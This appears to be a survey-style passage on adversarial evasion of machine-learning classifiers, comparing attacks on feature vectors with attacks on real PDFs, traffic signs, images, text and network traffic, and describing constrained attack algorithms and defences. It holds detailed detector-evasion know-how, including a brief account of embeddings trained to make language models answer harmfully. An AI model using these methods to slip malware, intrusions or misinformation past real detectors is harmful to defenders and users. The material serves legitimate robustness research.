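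Causal effects are also less exact. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes it two weeks later. Her ability is probably much the same, but her sleep and stress may have changed, so even someone who knew the average effect of office hours couldn't calculate her new mark. An attacker faces similar uncertainty if a feature depends on how other people react. A phisher who advertises a page more widely may raise its popularity ranking, but can't know by how much.

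A single action can also change several features at once without any of them causing the others. For example, a new job may change both income and length of employment. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to future work, but attackers who modify software face them constantly, because the code they insert also adds side-effect features.

### Correlations

Some features are correlated even though nothing in the extractor, the file format or the world forces them to be. Such a correlation doesn't forbid any feature vector, but breaking it can make the attacker's object unusual. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a loan applicant who reports a slightly higher income. The bank's model may accept the new figure, but a human reviewer may notice that it doesn't fit the applicant's job or declared expenses.

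Researchers disagree about whether attacks should have to produce rows that look plausible. Only 11 of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues considered whether an altered row did. Kireev and colleagues, whose study is among the 53, argue that the requirement excludes attacks that would work. This seems right if only the classifier examines the object. If a person or another program also examines it, plausibility does constrain the attacker, but the constraint comes from that inspection rather than from the features.

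Treating correlations between features as prohibitions can hide real attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes an attack called CaFA that uses two kinds of constraints. Structural constraints, such as types and ranges, come from how the designers built the features. Relational constraints are harder to specify, so an algorithm mines them from the data as denial constraints, each of which forbids a certain combination of values.

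A mining algorithm can detect that a combination of features is missing from a dataset, but not why. If no PDF with a script in a collection has more than five fonts, the algorithm might produce a rule that forbids such files, yet EvadeML produced them. A detector that seems robust against attacks that obey the mined rule could therefore be easy to evade in practice. Mined rules are more reliable if a domain expert checks whether each one follows from a definition or only reflects common practice.

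Defenders can use dependencies to detect attacks. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, Debicha and colleagues built a detector for altered network traffic from three models, one for features that an attacker can change directly, one for features that depend on those, and one for features the attacker can't change. Simonetto and colleagues added new features calculated from existing ones, so that an attacker who overlooks the calculation produces a contradictory vector. This second defence should catch attackers who edit vectors more easily than those who edit objects, because when someone changes the object, the extractor calculates the added features correctly and the vector contains no contradiction.

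### PDFrate: what the attacker asked for and what she got

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) measured how much these dependencies interfere with an attack on a real system. They attacked the online version of PDFrate, which showed users its score for any PDF they submitted.

PDFrate used 202 features. Its designers had described 135 of them publicly, and Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own extractor for these. Their software could set 35 features freely, mostly character counts in fields such as the author and title, and could only increase another 33, mostly keyword counts. The attacker could therefore directly modify 68 features, about a third of the total.

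Many of the features depend on one another. Adding lower-case letters to the author's name also changes the length of the name and the size of the file. The larger file size changes the relative positions of keywords elsewhere in the file, even though those keywords haven't moved.

Šrndić and Laskov used two methods to choose a target vector. The mimicry attack copied the modifiable features of a harmless file into the malicious one. It tried 30 harmless files for each malicious file and kept the result that scored best on a local model. The other attack followed the gradient of a substitute SVM, with an extra term that pulled the vector towards those of harmless files. In both cases, the software computed the whole target vector before changing the file. It then changed one feature at a time without accounting for dependencies, and Šrndić and Laskov hoped the resulting vector would be close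 enough to the target.

The table shows some of the features of one file after the gradient attack. The last column gives the likely reason for each result.

| Feature | Original | Requested | Obtained | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 | The count could rise freely |
| Script keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 | The count could only rise |
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 | It is the sum of four character counts |
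| Images | 0 | 0 | 11 | It is the sum of the counts for each image size |
| Relative position of first form keyword | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 | The file became longer |
| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 | No file has a negative size |
| Version | 0 | −4 | 0 | The value can't be negative |

The attack specified an author's name with 2 lower-case letters, 1 capital, 3 digits and 5 other characters, but a total length of 0. The real length was 2 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 11. The form keyword stayed about 192 bytes from the start of the file, but because the file grew, its relative position fell from 7% of the file's length to 0.7%.

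The same file also shows how easily an analyst could write too strict a rule. PDFrate counted keywords in the raw bytes without properly parsing the file, and found 14 markers for the start of an object but only 11 for the end. A rule requiring equal counts would have rejected the malicious file before anyone altered it.

The attacks still lowered PDFrate's scores substantially. Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training, 97 of which had a score of 100%. They checked each file with an online analysis service before and after the changes, and the exploits still worked. If the attacker knew only the features, the median score fell to 42% with mimicry and 34% with the gradient attack. If she also had the training data and knew the type of classifier, mimicry lowered the median to 28%. At least three quarters of the files scored below 50% in every setting except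 mimicry with knowledge of the features alone.

The attacks therefore still worked against the detector despite missing so many targets. One likely reason is that the gradient attack had moved every file far past the substitute model's boundary, which left room for error. Many of the unintended changes may also have been harmless to the attack or even helped it. Across the 100 files, the attacks changed about as many features indirectly as directly.

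A different attack on the same detector was much less effective when it had to produce files. PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had tested the detector by overwriting its six most important features with random values typical of harmless files. Detection dropped severely, but they had changed only the vectors. Šrndić and Laskov repeated the test with ten features and saw a similar drop on vectors, but the attack was ineffective on real files. Only five of the ten features could be modified. Changing one or two had some effect, but trying to change more caused further unintended changes.

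Smutz and Stavrou had also proposed defending the model by altering some of the malicious training examples in the same way as the expected attack. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this hardening worked against the random-value attack. It did almost nothing against their own mimicry attack, and accuracy fell below 10%. The model resisted mimicry when they hardened it with mimicry examples instead, so the defence worked only if the defender had anticipated the attack.

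The experiment doesn't establish that the unrealistic vectors used for hardening caused the failure. The mimicry attack tried to change all 68 modifiable features, while the random-value attack changed at most ten. Hardening with a realistic attack on the same ten features might have left the model just as unprepared for mimicry.

Šrndić (2017), in *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, reports that PDFrate's designers later found a better defence, which was to label a file "uncertain" if between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious". Most of the attacks had lowered scores only into this range. The success rate fell to 7% for attackers who knew the features, whether or not they also knew the type of classifier, and to 10% for those who knew the features and the training data. It was still 33% for attackers who knew all three. About 1.6% of harmless files were also labelled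 uncertain, and Šrndić expects that share to rise as new software produces PDFs unlike those in the training data.

### How many studies respect the dependencies

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues is the best available account of how researchers treat these constraints. They searched four databases in early 2025, followed citations and found 53 studies that introduced 61 attacks on tabular models. They excluded attacks that act before feature extraction, so the counts cover changes to feature vectors, not to the original objects.

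| Constraint | Studies that enforce it, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| At least some feasibility constraint | 44 |
| Valid types, ranges and encodings | 38 |
| Features that can't change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All of the last three | 13 |

The studies most often enforced constraints that can mostly be handled by giving each feature its own range. Nearly half ignored relations between features, and only a quarter enforced all three groups of constraints. Some may have had good reason, since not every dataset has features that depend on one another. Dyrmishi and colleagues couldn't tell whether studies left out constraints because their data was simple or because the constraints were hard to enforce.

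The figure of 28 probably overstates how many attacks kept the relations intact. Researchers enforced explicit rules in 19 studies, writing them by hand in 14 and extracting them automatically in five. Thirteen studies, some of which also used explicit rules, relied on methods meant to preserve the relations implicitly. In most of these, researchers trained a generative model to imitate the data and assumed that its output would follow the same rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite experiments by Stoian and colleagues in which up to 99% of the rows from such models violated known constraints.

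New studies still leave these constraints out. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests evasion on two network intrusion datasets and assumes the attacker can control every retained feature. The paper acknowledges that its largest changes may be unrealistic for some network features, and leaves limits on types, ranges, fixed features and relations between features to future work.

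## Images, text and network traffic as test cases

Features in tabular data often depend on one another because an extractor calculates several of them from the same object. A digital image needs hardly any calculation, since an uncompressed file already stores each pixel as a whole number, or as three for a colour image, and the model's input is a rescaled copy of those numbers. An attacker who uploads a picture to an online classifier can set any pixel without affecting the rest, so input-level, feature-level and independent-feature manipulation can produce nearly the same set of feature vectors.

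The feature vector an attack produces differs slightly from the one extracted from the saved image, because saving rounds each pixel to a whole number. The extractor typically divides each stored value by 255, so a pixel of 100 becomes about 0.3922. If an attack changes that feature to 0.3935, the nearest stored value is still 100, and the change disappears when the attacker saves the image. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, tested 20 public attack tools for this effect. Rounding lowered the success rate of 14 tools, and for six the drop was more than 70 percentage points. In the worst cases, the rate fell from 100% to about 10%.

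The simple remedy is to allow only the 256 values that a file can store. Bu and colleagues' own attack searched over whole numbers from the start and succeeded almost every time. With digital images, researchers can therefore still work with vectors and expect the results to hold for files.

### A scene in front of a camera

*The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht et al., 2019) distinguishes an attacker with a "digital data feed", who can change an image's pixel values, from one with a "physical data feed", who can only place objects where a camera will see them. It also lists a spatial constraint, which limits the attacker to part of the image.

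In a physical attack, the object being changed is the scene, and the camera is part of the feature extractor. A sticker on a stop sign changes many pixels at once, and their values depend on the distance, angle, weather and camera. The attacker can't change one pixel alone or keep a change constant from one frame to the next. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical attacks usually need much larger changes than digital ones because the camera doesn't preserve small changes.

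In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four car models sold in the US. The stickers were meant to stop the cars from detecting a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. The researchers designed them on public machine-learning models because they had no access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

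Wang and colleagues first repeated three of the attacks on research models and got success rates close to the published ones or higher, so poor replication doesn't explain the drop. Since the original papers had also tested physical signs, the drop seems to come mostly from the move to complete commercial systems rather than from using physical signs instead of digital images. Some attacks still worked every time against particular functions, so the cars were not safe in general.

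One likely cause is that a car keeps each detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works independently at each with a probability of 0.9, it hides the sign for the whole approach with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The car has to detect a fake sign only once, so even a probability of 0.1 at each moment gives the attacker a 65% chance of success. Successive frames look alike, so the real moments aren't independent and the effect is probably smaller. Still, when Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for the memory, some success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

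### Functional attacks: equal values change alike

Dimming the lights in a room darkens many pixels together. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, impose a similar dependency on digital images. In the usual additive attack, each feature gets its own change:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ).

In a functional attack, a single function h changes every feature:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (h(x₁), …, h(xₙ)).

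Two pixels with the same value before the attack must therefore have the same value after it. The attacker can lighten every pixel of a particular shade of red, but not just some of them.

Respecting a dependency lets the attacker make larger changes to an image, whereas in the flow example it only removed vectors from the attacker's choices. People notice scattered noise more easily than a uniform shift in colour, so Laidlaw and Feizi let each red, green and blue value change by about 25 levels out of 255, compared with 8 in their additive attack.

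They also prove that combining the two kinds of change can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose two pixels each have a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The additive attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03, and the functional attacker may brighten or darken the whole image by up to 10%. Darkening both pixels by 10% gives (0.45, 0.45), and then raising the first by 0.03 gives (0.48, 0.45). The additive attacker can't produce this result alone, because the second pixel has changed by 0.05, which is over the limit. The functional attacker can't either, because brightening or darkening the whole image keeps equal pixels equal.

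The table shows how often a network classified small photographs correctly under each attack. The recolouring attack here uses a colour scale designed to match human perception.

| Training | No attack | Additive | Recolouring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Hardened against additive changes | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 8.9% |
| Hardened against recolouring | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 0.9% |
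| Hardened against both | 88.5% | 7.5% | 19.5% | 5.2% |

The second model's accuracy is 30.6% under additive changes alone but 8.9% when the attacker can also recolour the image, so testing only additive changes would overstate its robustness. Part of this difference arises because the combined attack is allowed to change each pixel more. Oddly, the model hardened against additive changes resisted recolouring better than the one hardened against recolouring.

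The rule that equal values change alike may not have restricted the attacker much in this experiment. The attacker can set the function's value separately at each of 16,384 points on a grid of colours, while each photograph has only 1,024 pixels, many of which probably differ slightly in colour. A second rule, that similar colours should change similarly, probably does more to keep the image looking natural, although the attack only penalises violations of this rule and doesn't forbid them.

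Pixels with equal values in an image file can change independently, so requiring them to change together was Laidlaw and Feizi's choice. They suggest the same idea could apply to replacing a word with its synonym throughout a document, or changing all of someone's financial transactions in the same way. They also expect large uniform changes to survive being photographed better than small separate ones, though their experiments are all digital.

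### Attributes such as glasses, hair and smiles

Some papers on images use "feature" for something a person would describe, such as a smile. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) attack a classifier that labels faces as male or female. They start from a photograph x and a short list of attributes a, such as age, skin complexion and whether the person wears glasses. A generative model G, a network trained to produce images, redraws the face with those attributes. The attack adjusts a until the classifier mislabels the new picture, G(x, a).

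Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, do something similar with handwritten digits and faces. In one example, changing the thickness of the strokes makes a classifier label a 7 as a 1. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, call their attacks "feature-level". They change an image generator's latents, the internal numbers from which it produces a picture.

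None of these is feature-level manipulation as defined here, because the classifier receives pixels, not attributes or latents. The generator is the attacker's tool, like a photo editor, for changing the object before the feature extractor runs. The attack would be feature-level only if the classifier's input were a list of attributes, with one number for glasses and another for hair colour, and the attacker could change that list directly.

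*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches over the latents of a generative model but limits how much the pixels can change after decoding. Although the search takes place in latent space, its goal is still to find an image to submit.

An attacker who changes a single attribute, such as the number for "glasses", alters thousands of pixels together rather than one. The attributes may also depend on one another. Joshi and colleagues found it hard to train a model that edits several attributes separately, and note that "semantic attributes cannot be perfectly decoupled". The attack became stronger when the attacker could adjust more attributes.

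These attacks can make changes that a pixel budget would rule out. Casper and colleagues noticed that patterns of coloured circles made a network mistake bees for flies, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. A person would still see a bee, next to a traffic light. Casper and colleagues also printed and photographed some of their generated patches, which still fooled the network. This test is better evidence about physical attacks than a generated picture of someone in glasses, since real glasses on that person might produce quite different pixels.

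### When a model no longer reads pixels

Pixels and features are also distinct in models that first convert an image into a short sequence of codes from a fixed list, because another network then reads only the codes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports that on two such models, with 128 codes per image, even unsuccessful attacks changed 125 or 126 codes on average. An attacker who can submit images controls every pixel but is unlikely to be able to change one code without changing others. The number of changed codes is also almost useless for telling whether an attack worked.

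### Words and the vectors that represent them

Language models convert text into numbers in a similar way. A tokeniser splits the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and a table maps each token to a list of numbers, called its embedding. The tokeniser and the table together are the feature extractor. An attacker who types a message can only choose tokens, and each choice sets all the numbers in that token's embedding at once. With write access to the embeddings, the attacker could change any number by any amount.

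The reachable vectors are therefore isolated points. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the gaps between them in BERT-tiny, a small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The embeddings of the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one number, and a typical token's nearest neighbour is 0.106 away. The paper proves properties of the model for changes of up to 0.001 to each number in an embedding. Changes that small cannot turn one token into another, so the paper acknowledges that the proof covers attackers who write to the embeddings but not those who swap words.

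Many changes to token embeddings have no counterpart in text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports changes that substantially altered the model's internal representations but left the original token as the nearest one at every position, so converting them to text would return the original sentence. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), an attack succeeded with an altered embedding, but replacing that embedding with the nearest real tokens usually moved it so far that the attack stopped working. This is another case of the inverse mapping problem, and here some vectors have no corresponding input because the vocabulary is finite.

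For this reason, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests real token sequences as well as embeddings when it attacks models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. Its search over tokens didn't always help the attacker. One model's average score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 after the search added 100 tokens meant to raise it.

Attacks on embeddings also depend on one particular model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two models that compute the same function but store their intermediate results differently. Suppose the first model converts each text into two internal numbers and uses the first as its score. The second model stores the same numbers in the opposite order and uses the second as its score. Both models give any text the same score, so an attack that changes the text works equally well on both. But adding 1 to the first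 stored number raises the first model's score by 1 and leaves the second model's score unchanged.

Their experiments mostly support this. They trained 80 embeddings to make one language model produce harmful answers, then gave them to other models with vectors of the same length. The embeddings rarely made those models more harmful, except where two models' internal representations were closely aligned. Text attacks developed on two models that read text and images carried over to some of 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. An attacker can prepare a text on her own computer and try it elsewhere, but an attack on embeddings usually requires knowledge of the target model and a way to write embeddings to its input.

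A few services let clients send embeddings instead of text. vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, has an option for this that the operator can switch on. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* warns operators to enable it only for trusted users, though the danger it mentions is that wrongly shaped inputs may crash the program. NVIDIA offers a similar option and lists privacy among the reasons for it, since clients can convert confidential text before sending it. Feature-level manipulation is a realistic threat on a server with such an option enabled, but not on an ordinary chat service, where the user's text always goes through the tokeniser.

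Developers can still learn from attacks that their users can't carry out. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), the results of attacks on a model's internals helped predict how well the most successful text attack would do.

### Keeping the meaning of a text

Any sentence that someone can type is realisable, but it may not be useful to the attacker, who needs it to still tell readers what she wanted to tell them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) lists edits to characters, words and tokens, and the insertion of whole passages. Replacing words is a particular problem because few words are exact synonyms. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack on a news classifier replaces "Congress" with "Senate". The article's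 topic hasn't changed, so the classifier should give the same answer. But the Senate is only one of the two chambers of Congress, so a fact-checker might have to change its verdict after the same edit.

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attacker that could replace or delete words and see the probabilities that the classifier assigned. The attacker targeted three classifiers on five tasks, such as recognising propaganda and checking claims against evidence, and changed the decision for about 97% of the texts. A program that compares meanings rated the altered texts as fairly similar to the originals, with an average of 0.84 out of 1 for the fact-checking texts aimed at the most robust classifier.

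Human judgments differed from the program's output. Judges examined a sample of the fact-checking texts, nearly all aimed at that same classifier, and found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the replacement words caused the changes in meaning. A language model had proposed words that fitted the sentence, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

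If an edit turns a false claim into a true one, the classifier is right to change its answer, and the attacker has not evaded it. Most of the successes in this sample were therefore probably not evasions. The judges saw only one of the five tasks, so the share may differ for long news articles, in which the attack changed a smaller fraction of the words. Even so, a success rate for text means little unless people have read the edited texts.

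### Packets and the statistics of a flow

An attacker on a network controls the packets she sends, but the detector's features often summarise a whole conversation over time, including the replies. She can influence the size of a reply by requesting something else, but another machine generates it and sets its timing. Even adding a packet of her own changes several statistics at once, as in the flow example. She may also have to act before she knows the final feature values. To handle this, Tan and colleagues built an attack that predicts a flow's features while the flow is still in progress.

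*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes the Phantom State Attack, in which the attacker can only change when her own packets are sent. She can shift their timing by no more than the natural variation in their spacing, with an overall cap of between 0.1 and 1 second. She can't change the contents of any packet, query the detector or see its parameters.

Timing matters because the detector divides time into two-second windows and calculates five features for each flow in each window: the number of packets, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. If a packet moves from one window into the next, all five features can change in both windows.

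Ennaji and colleagues used recorded traffic from two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, with seven kinds of malicious activity from each. They trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) on 70% of the flows, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with five random seeds. They recalculated all the features after shifting the packets, so this is input-level manipulation. For seven of the 14 kinds of activity, the table shows the share of previously detected windows that escaped detection when the cap was 1 second.

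| Dataset and activity | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| DataSense, malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |

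The attack had almost no effect on five of the seven activities in ToN-IoT, even though it moved packets between windows there too. It worked best on the two denial-of-service activities in DataSense, which send packets slowly. But moving a few packets can leave a window empty, and Ennaji and colleagues count an empty window as an evasion. The detector has no vector to misclassify in an empty window, and it may still catch the moved packets in the neighbouring one. They also describe a success rate that leaves out empty windows, but they don't give its values, so the highest figures in the table are hard to interpret.

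They also don't give figures for a weaker attacker who can only delay packets. This case matters because a packet that answers a message from another device can't leave before that message arrives. The experiment changed timestamps in recordings, so no device could respond differently or fail to respond, and the results may include shifts that would be impossible on a live network.

Large shifts were also easier to detect. When shifts were capped at 0.1 seconds, 84% of the altered backdoor traffic passed a set of four timing checks, but only 34% passed when the cap was 1 second.

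For comparison, Ennaji and colleagues let another attacker change the five features directly and query the random forest. On the backdoor traffic, this attacker succeeded more often than the one who could only shift packets, but needed 29,120 queries. Direct changes, including random ones, also left roughly 44% to 67% of the windows with a packet count, duration and gaps that contradicted one another, compared with 3% to 15% of the backdoor windows after the timing attack.

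It is strange that the timing attack ever failed the check, because the duration always equals the mean gap multiplied by one less than the number of packets if the extractor measures the duration and the gaps from the packets in a window. Ennaji and colleagues attribute the failures to unusual cases in windows with few packets, and in some DataSense categories the timing attack failed about as often as the direct changes did. The check therefore probably rejects some traffic that can occur, so an analyst who used it as a feature constraint would exclude vectors that the attacker can reach.

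### Who can write to what

The table compares access to the object with access to the numbers the model reads.

| Domain | Who can change the object | What the model reads | Who can write to that directly | Can one feature change alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital image | Anyone who can submit a file | Rescaled pixels | Someone with access to the system after the rescaling | Yes, in steps of one stored level |
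| Physical scene | Anyone who can reach the sign or other object | Pixels from a camera, over many frames | Someone who controls the camera's output | No, a sticker changes many pixels |
| Image converted to codes | Anyone who can submit a file | A short sequence of codes | Someone with access between the two networks | Rarely, since small pixel changes can alter nearly every code |
| Text | Anyone who can submit text | An embedding for each token | Whoever runs the model, and clients allowed to send embeddings | Not by choosing words, since each token sets a whole embedding |
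| Network traffic | Each party, for the packets it sends | Statistics over a flow or a window | Someone inside the monitoring system | Rarely, since one packet affects several statistics |

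## Finding attacks that respect the dependencies

A researcher who attacks vectors instead of objects has to write the dependencies down as feature constraints (Ω) and make the search respect them.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

A true-or-false rule gives a search little guidance, because a vector that almost obeys it gets the same result as one that is far off. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) therefore converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the vector gets further from obeying it.

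One of their datasets, LCLD, comes from the loan company Lending Club. The model predicts whether a borrower will repay, and the attacker is an applicant whom the model would turn down. If L is the size of the loan, R the monthly interest rate and T the number of monthly payments, the monthly instalment I must satisfy

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

The penalty for an equation is the absolute difference between its two sides. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers only the instalment, to $300, the penalty is 32.14. If it also lowers the loan to $9,000, the equation gives an instalment of $298.93, and the penalty falls to 1.07.

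An inequality a ≤ b has the penalty max(0, a − b). *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant's salary s, which can't be negative. The penalty is max(0, −s), which is 0 for any salary of zero or more and 500 for a salary of −$500. The same formula works when a and b are both features. In a dataset of web addresses, the hostname can't be longer than the whole address. If it is longer, the penalty is the number of extra characters.

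If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up. If satisfying either one is enough, the smaller penalty counts. The second case includes conditional rules, because "if an address contains 'http', it must contain a slash" means the same as "the address contains no 'http' or at least one slash".

### Following the gradient

The standard gradient attack on image models is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step it moves every feature slightly in the direction that increases the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, and then pulls the vector back within the perturbation budget. Simonetto and colleagues' constrained version, CPGD, subtracts the penalties from the loss. It looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

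loss(x + δ) − total penalty(x + δ).

The attack starts from the original vector and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of this difference for the features the attacker can change.
2. Move each of those features a small step in the direction its gradient indicates.
3. Repair the features in any rule whose penalty is unsuitable for gradient search.
4. Pull the vector back within the budget.

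Simonetto and colleagues compared CPGD with plain PGD and with PGD followed by a solver, a program that looks for a nearby vector that obeys all the rules. They attacked a neural network for loans, using 4,000 applications, and another that detects botnet traffic, using 389 samples. The loan data had ten rules relating features to one another, and the botnet data had 360. The table also includes their evolutionary attack, MOEVA.

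| Attack | Loans: obeys the rules | Loans: fools the model | Loans: both | Botnet: obeys the rules | Botnet: fools the model | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CPGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| MOEVA | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plain PGD evaded the botnet detector every time, but none of the vectors it produced satisfied the rules. The solver could fix all of these vectors, but the detector then caught every one. Enforcing the rules only after finding a vector that evades detection can easily undo the evasion.

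CPGD did better on the loan data, where 9.9% of the vectors both obeyed the rules and fooled the model. About 13.6% would have done both if the two outcomes had been unrelated, so the two aims seem to have conflicted. CPGD failed completely on the botnet data. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the 360 penalties, whose gradients point in different and sometimes opposite directions.

### Evolving a population of vectors

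MOEVA doesn't use gradients. It keeps a population of candidate vectors and improves them over many generations:

1. It fills the population with copies of the original vector, which already obeys every rule.
2. It creates new candidates by combining features from two existing ones, then randomly alters some of the features the attacker can change, keeping each within its own range.
3. It gives every candidate three scores: the model's probability for the malicious class, the distance from the original, and the total penalty.
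4. It discards candidates that others beat. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one.

MOEVA keeps the scores separate, so a candidate that evades the model but slightly breaks a rule can survive long enough to combine with one that obeys the rules. The attacker needs only the model's probabilities, so MOEVA also works on random forests, which have no useful gradient. Against forests trained on four datasets, it succeeded for 5.4% to 41.5% of the original vectors.

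The search is slow, and stopping it early can make a detector look more robust than it is. MOEVA succeeded against the botnet-detection network for 12.9% of the samples after 100 generations, 99.5% after 500 and 100% after 1,000.

Simonetto and colleagues also tested a defence that adds calculated features. Each new feature records whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and a new rule requires it to match that definition. CPGD's success rate on loans fell from 9.9% to 0%, and MOEVA's fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on loans and from 100% to 0% on the botnet data. But these attacks searched for the new features' values along with the others, and an attack that instead recalculated them after every change would probably do better.

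### Recalculating features during the search

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses recalculation to improve the gradient search. Its attack, CAPGD, finds rules that set one feature equal to an expression, and after every step it overwrites that feature with the expression's value. If a step lowers the loan to $9,000 and the instalment to $300, CAPGD changes the instalment to $298.93. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes an earlier attack, FENCE, that also updates features according to their dependencies at each gradient step.

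CAPGD differs from CPGD in three other ways. It halves its step size when progress stalls, instead of following a fixed schedule. It carries some of each step's movement into the next. It runs twice, once from the original vector and once from a random point within the budget, so it is less likely to get stuck among invalid vectors.

In tests on four datasets and five neural network designs, CAPGD succeeded for 6,597 original vectors on which the older gradient attacks failed, and for all 132 on which CPGD succeeded. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPGD, which took only ten steps here but 1,000 in the 2021 experiments. CAPGD was much weaker on loans without the repair, with one network, TabNet, classifying 30.4% of the attacked applications correctly instead of 6.3%. Switching off the repair made no real difference on web addresses, probably because the rules there are mostly inequalities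 and conditions, with no equation to recalculate.

The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the vectors where CAPGD failed. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of vectors still classified correctly and the time the two slower attacks took.

| Dataset and model | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Time, MOEVA | Time, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 75 s | 17 s |
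| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 124 s | 83 s |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 60 s | 57 s |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 157 s | 182 s |
| Botnet traffic, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 105 s | 119 s |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 77 s | 25 s |

The gradient search, CAPGD, works well on some datasets but fails on the botnet data, where using it alone would have made TabNet look perfectly robust. CAA can also be misleading if MOEVA runs for too few generations. Another network, RLN, still caught 94.0% of botnet traffic after the usual 100 generations, but less than 40% after 200 and none after 1,000.

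### Projecting onto rules mined from data

For these attacks, Simonetto and colleagues had to specify the rules for each dataset. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead mines denial constraints from the data. Each constraint compares the attacked row with a real row from the training data. For example, a constraint might forbid a web address from being shorter than a particular real address while containing more digits. The mining algorithm tolerates a violation rate of up to 1%, because otherwise a single corrupt record could eliminate a good rule.

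CaFA then attacks in two stages. The first, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables by scaling each step to the feature's range, rounding integer features to whole numbers and replacing a category only with another valid category. CaFA can run TabPGD repeatedly, each time freezing the feature that contributes least, to change as few features as possible.

In the second stage, a logic solver called Z3 changes the vector to satisfy all the mined rules. It looks for new values for a few features and holds the rest fixed. A binary search finds a small number of features to let the solver change, up to half of them. PGD followed by a solver had failed in 2021, but in CaFA the solver has less to fix and changes less.

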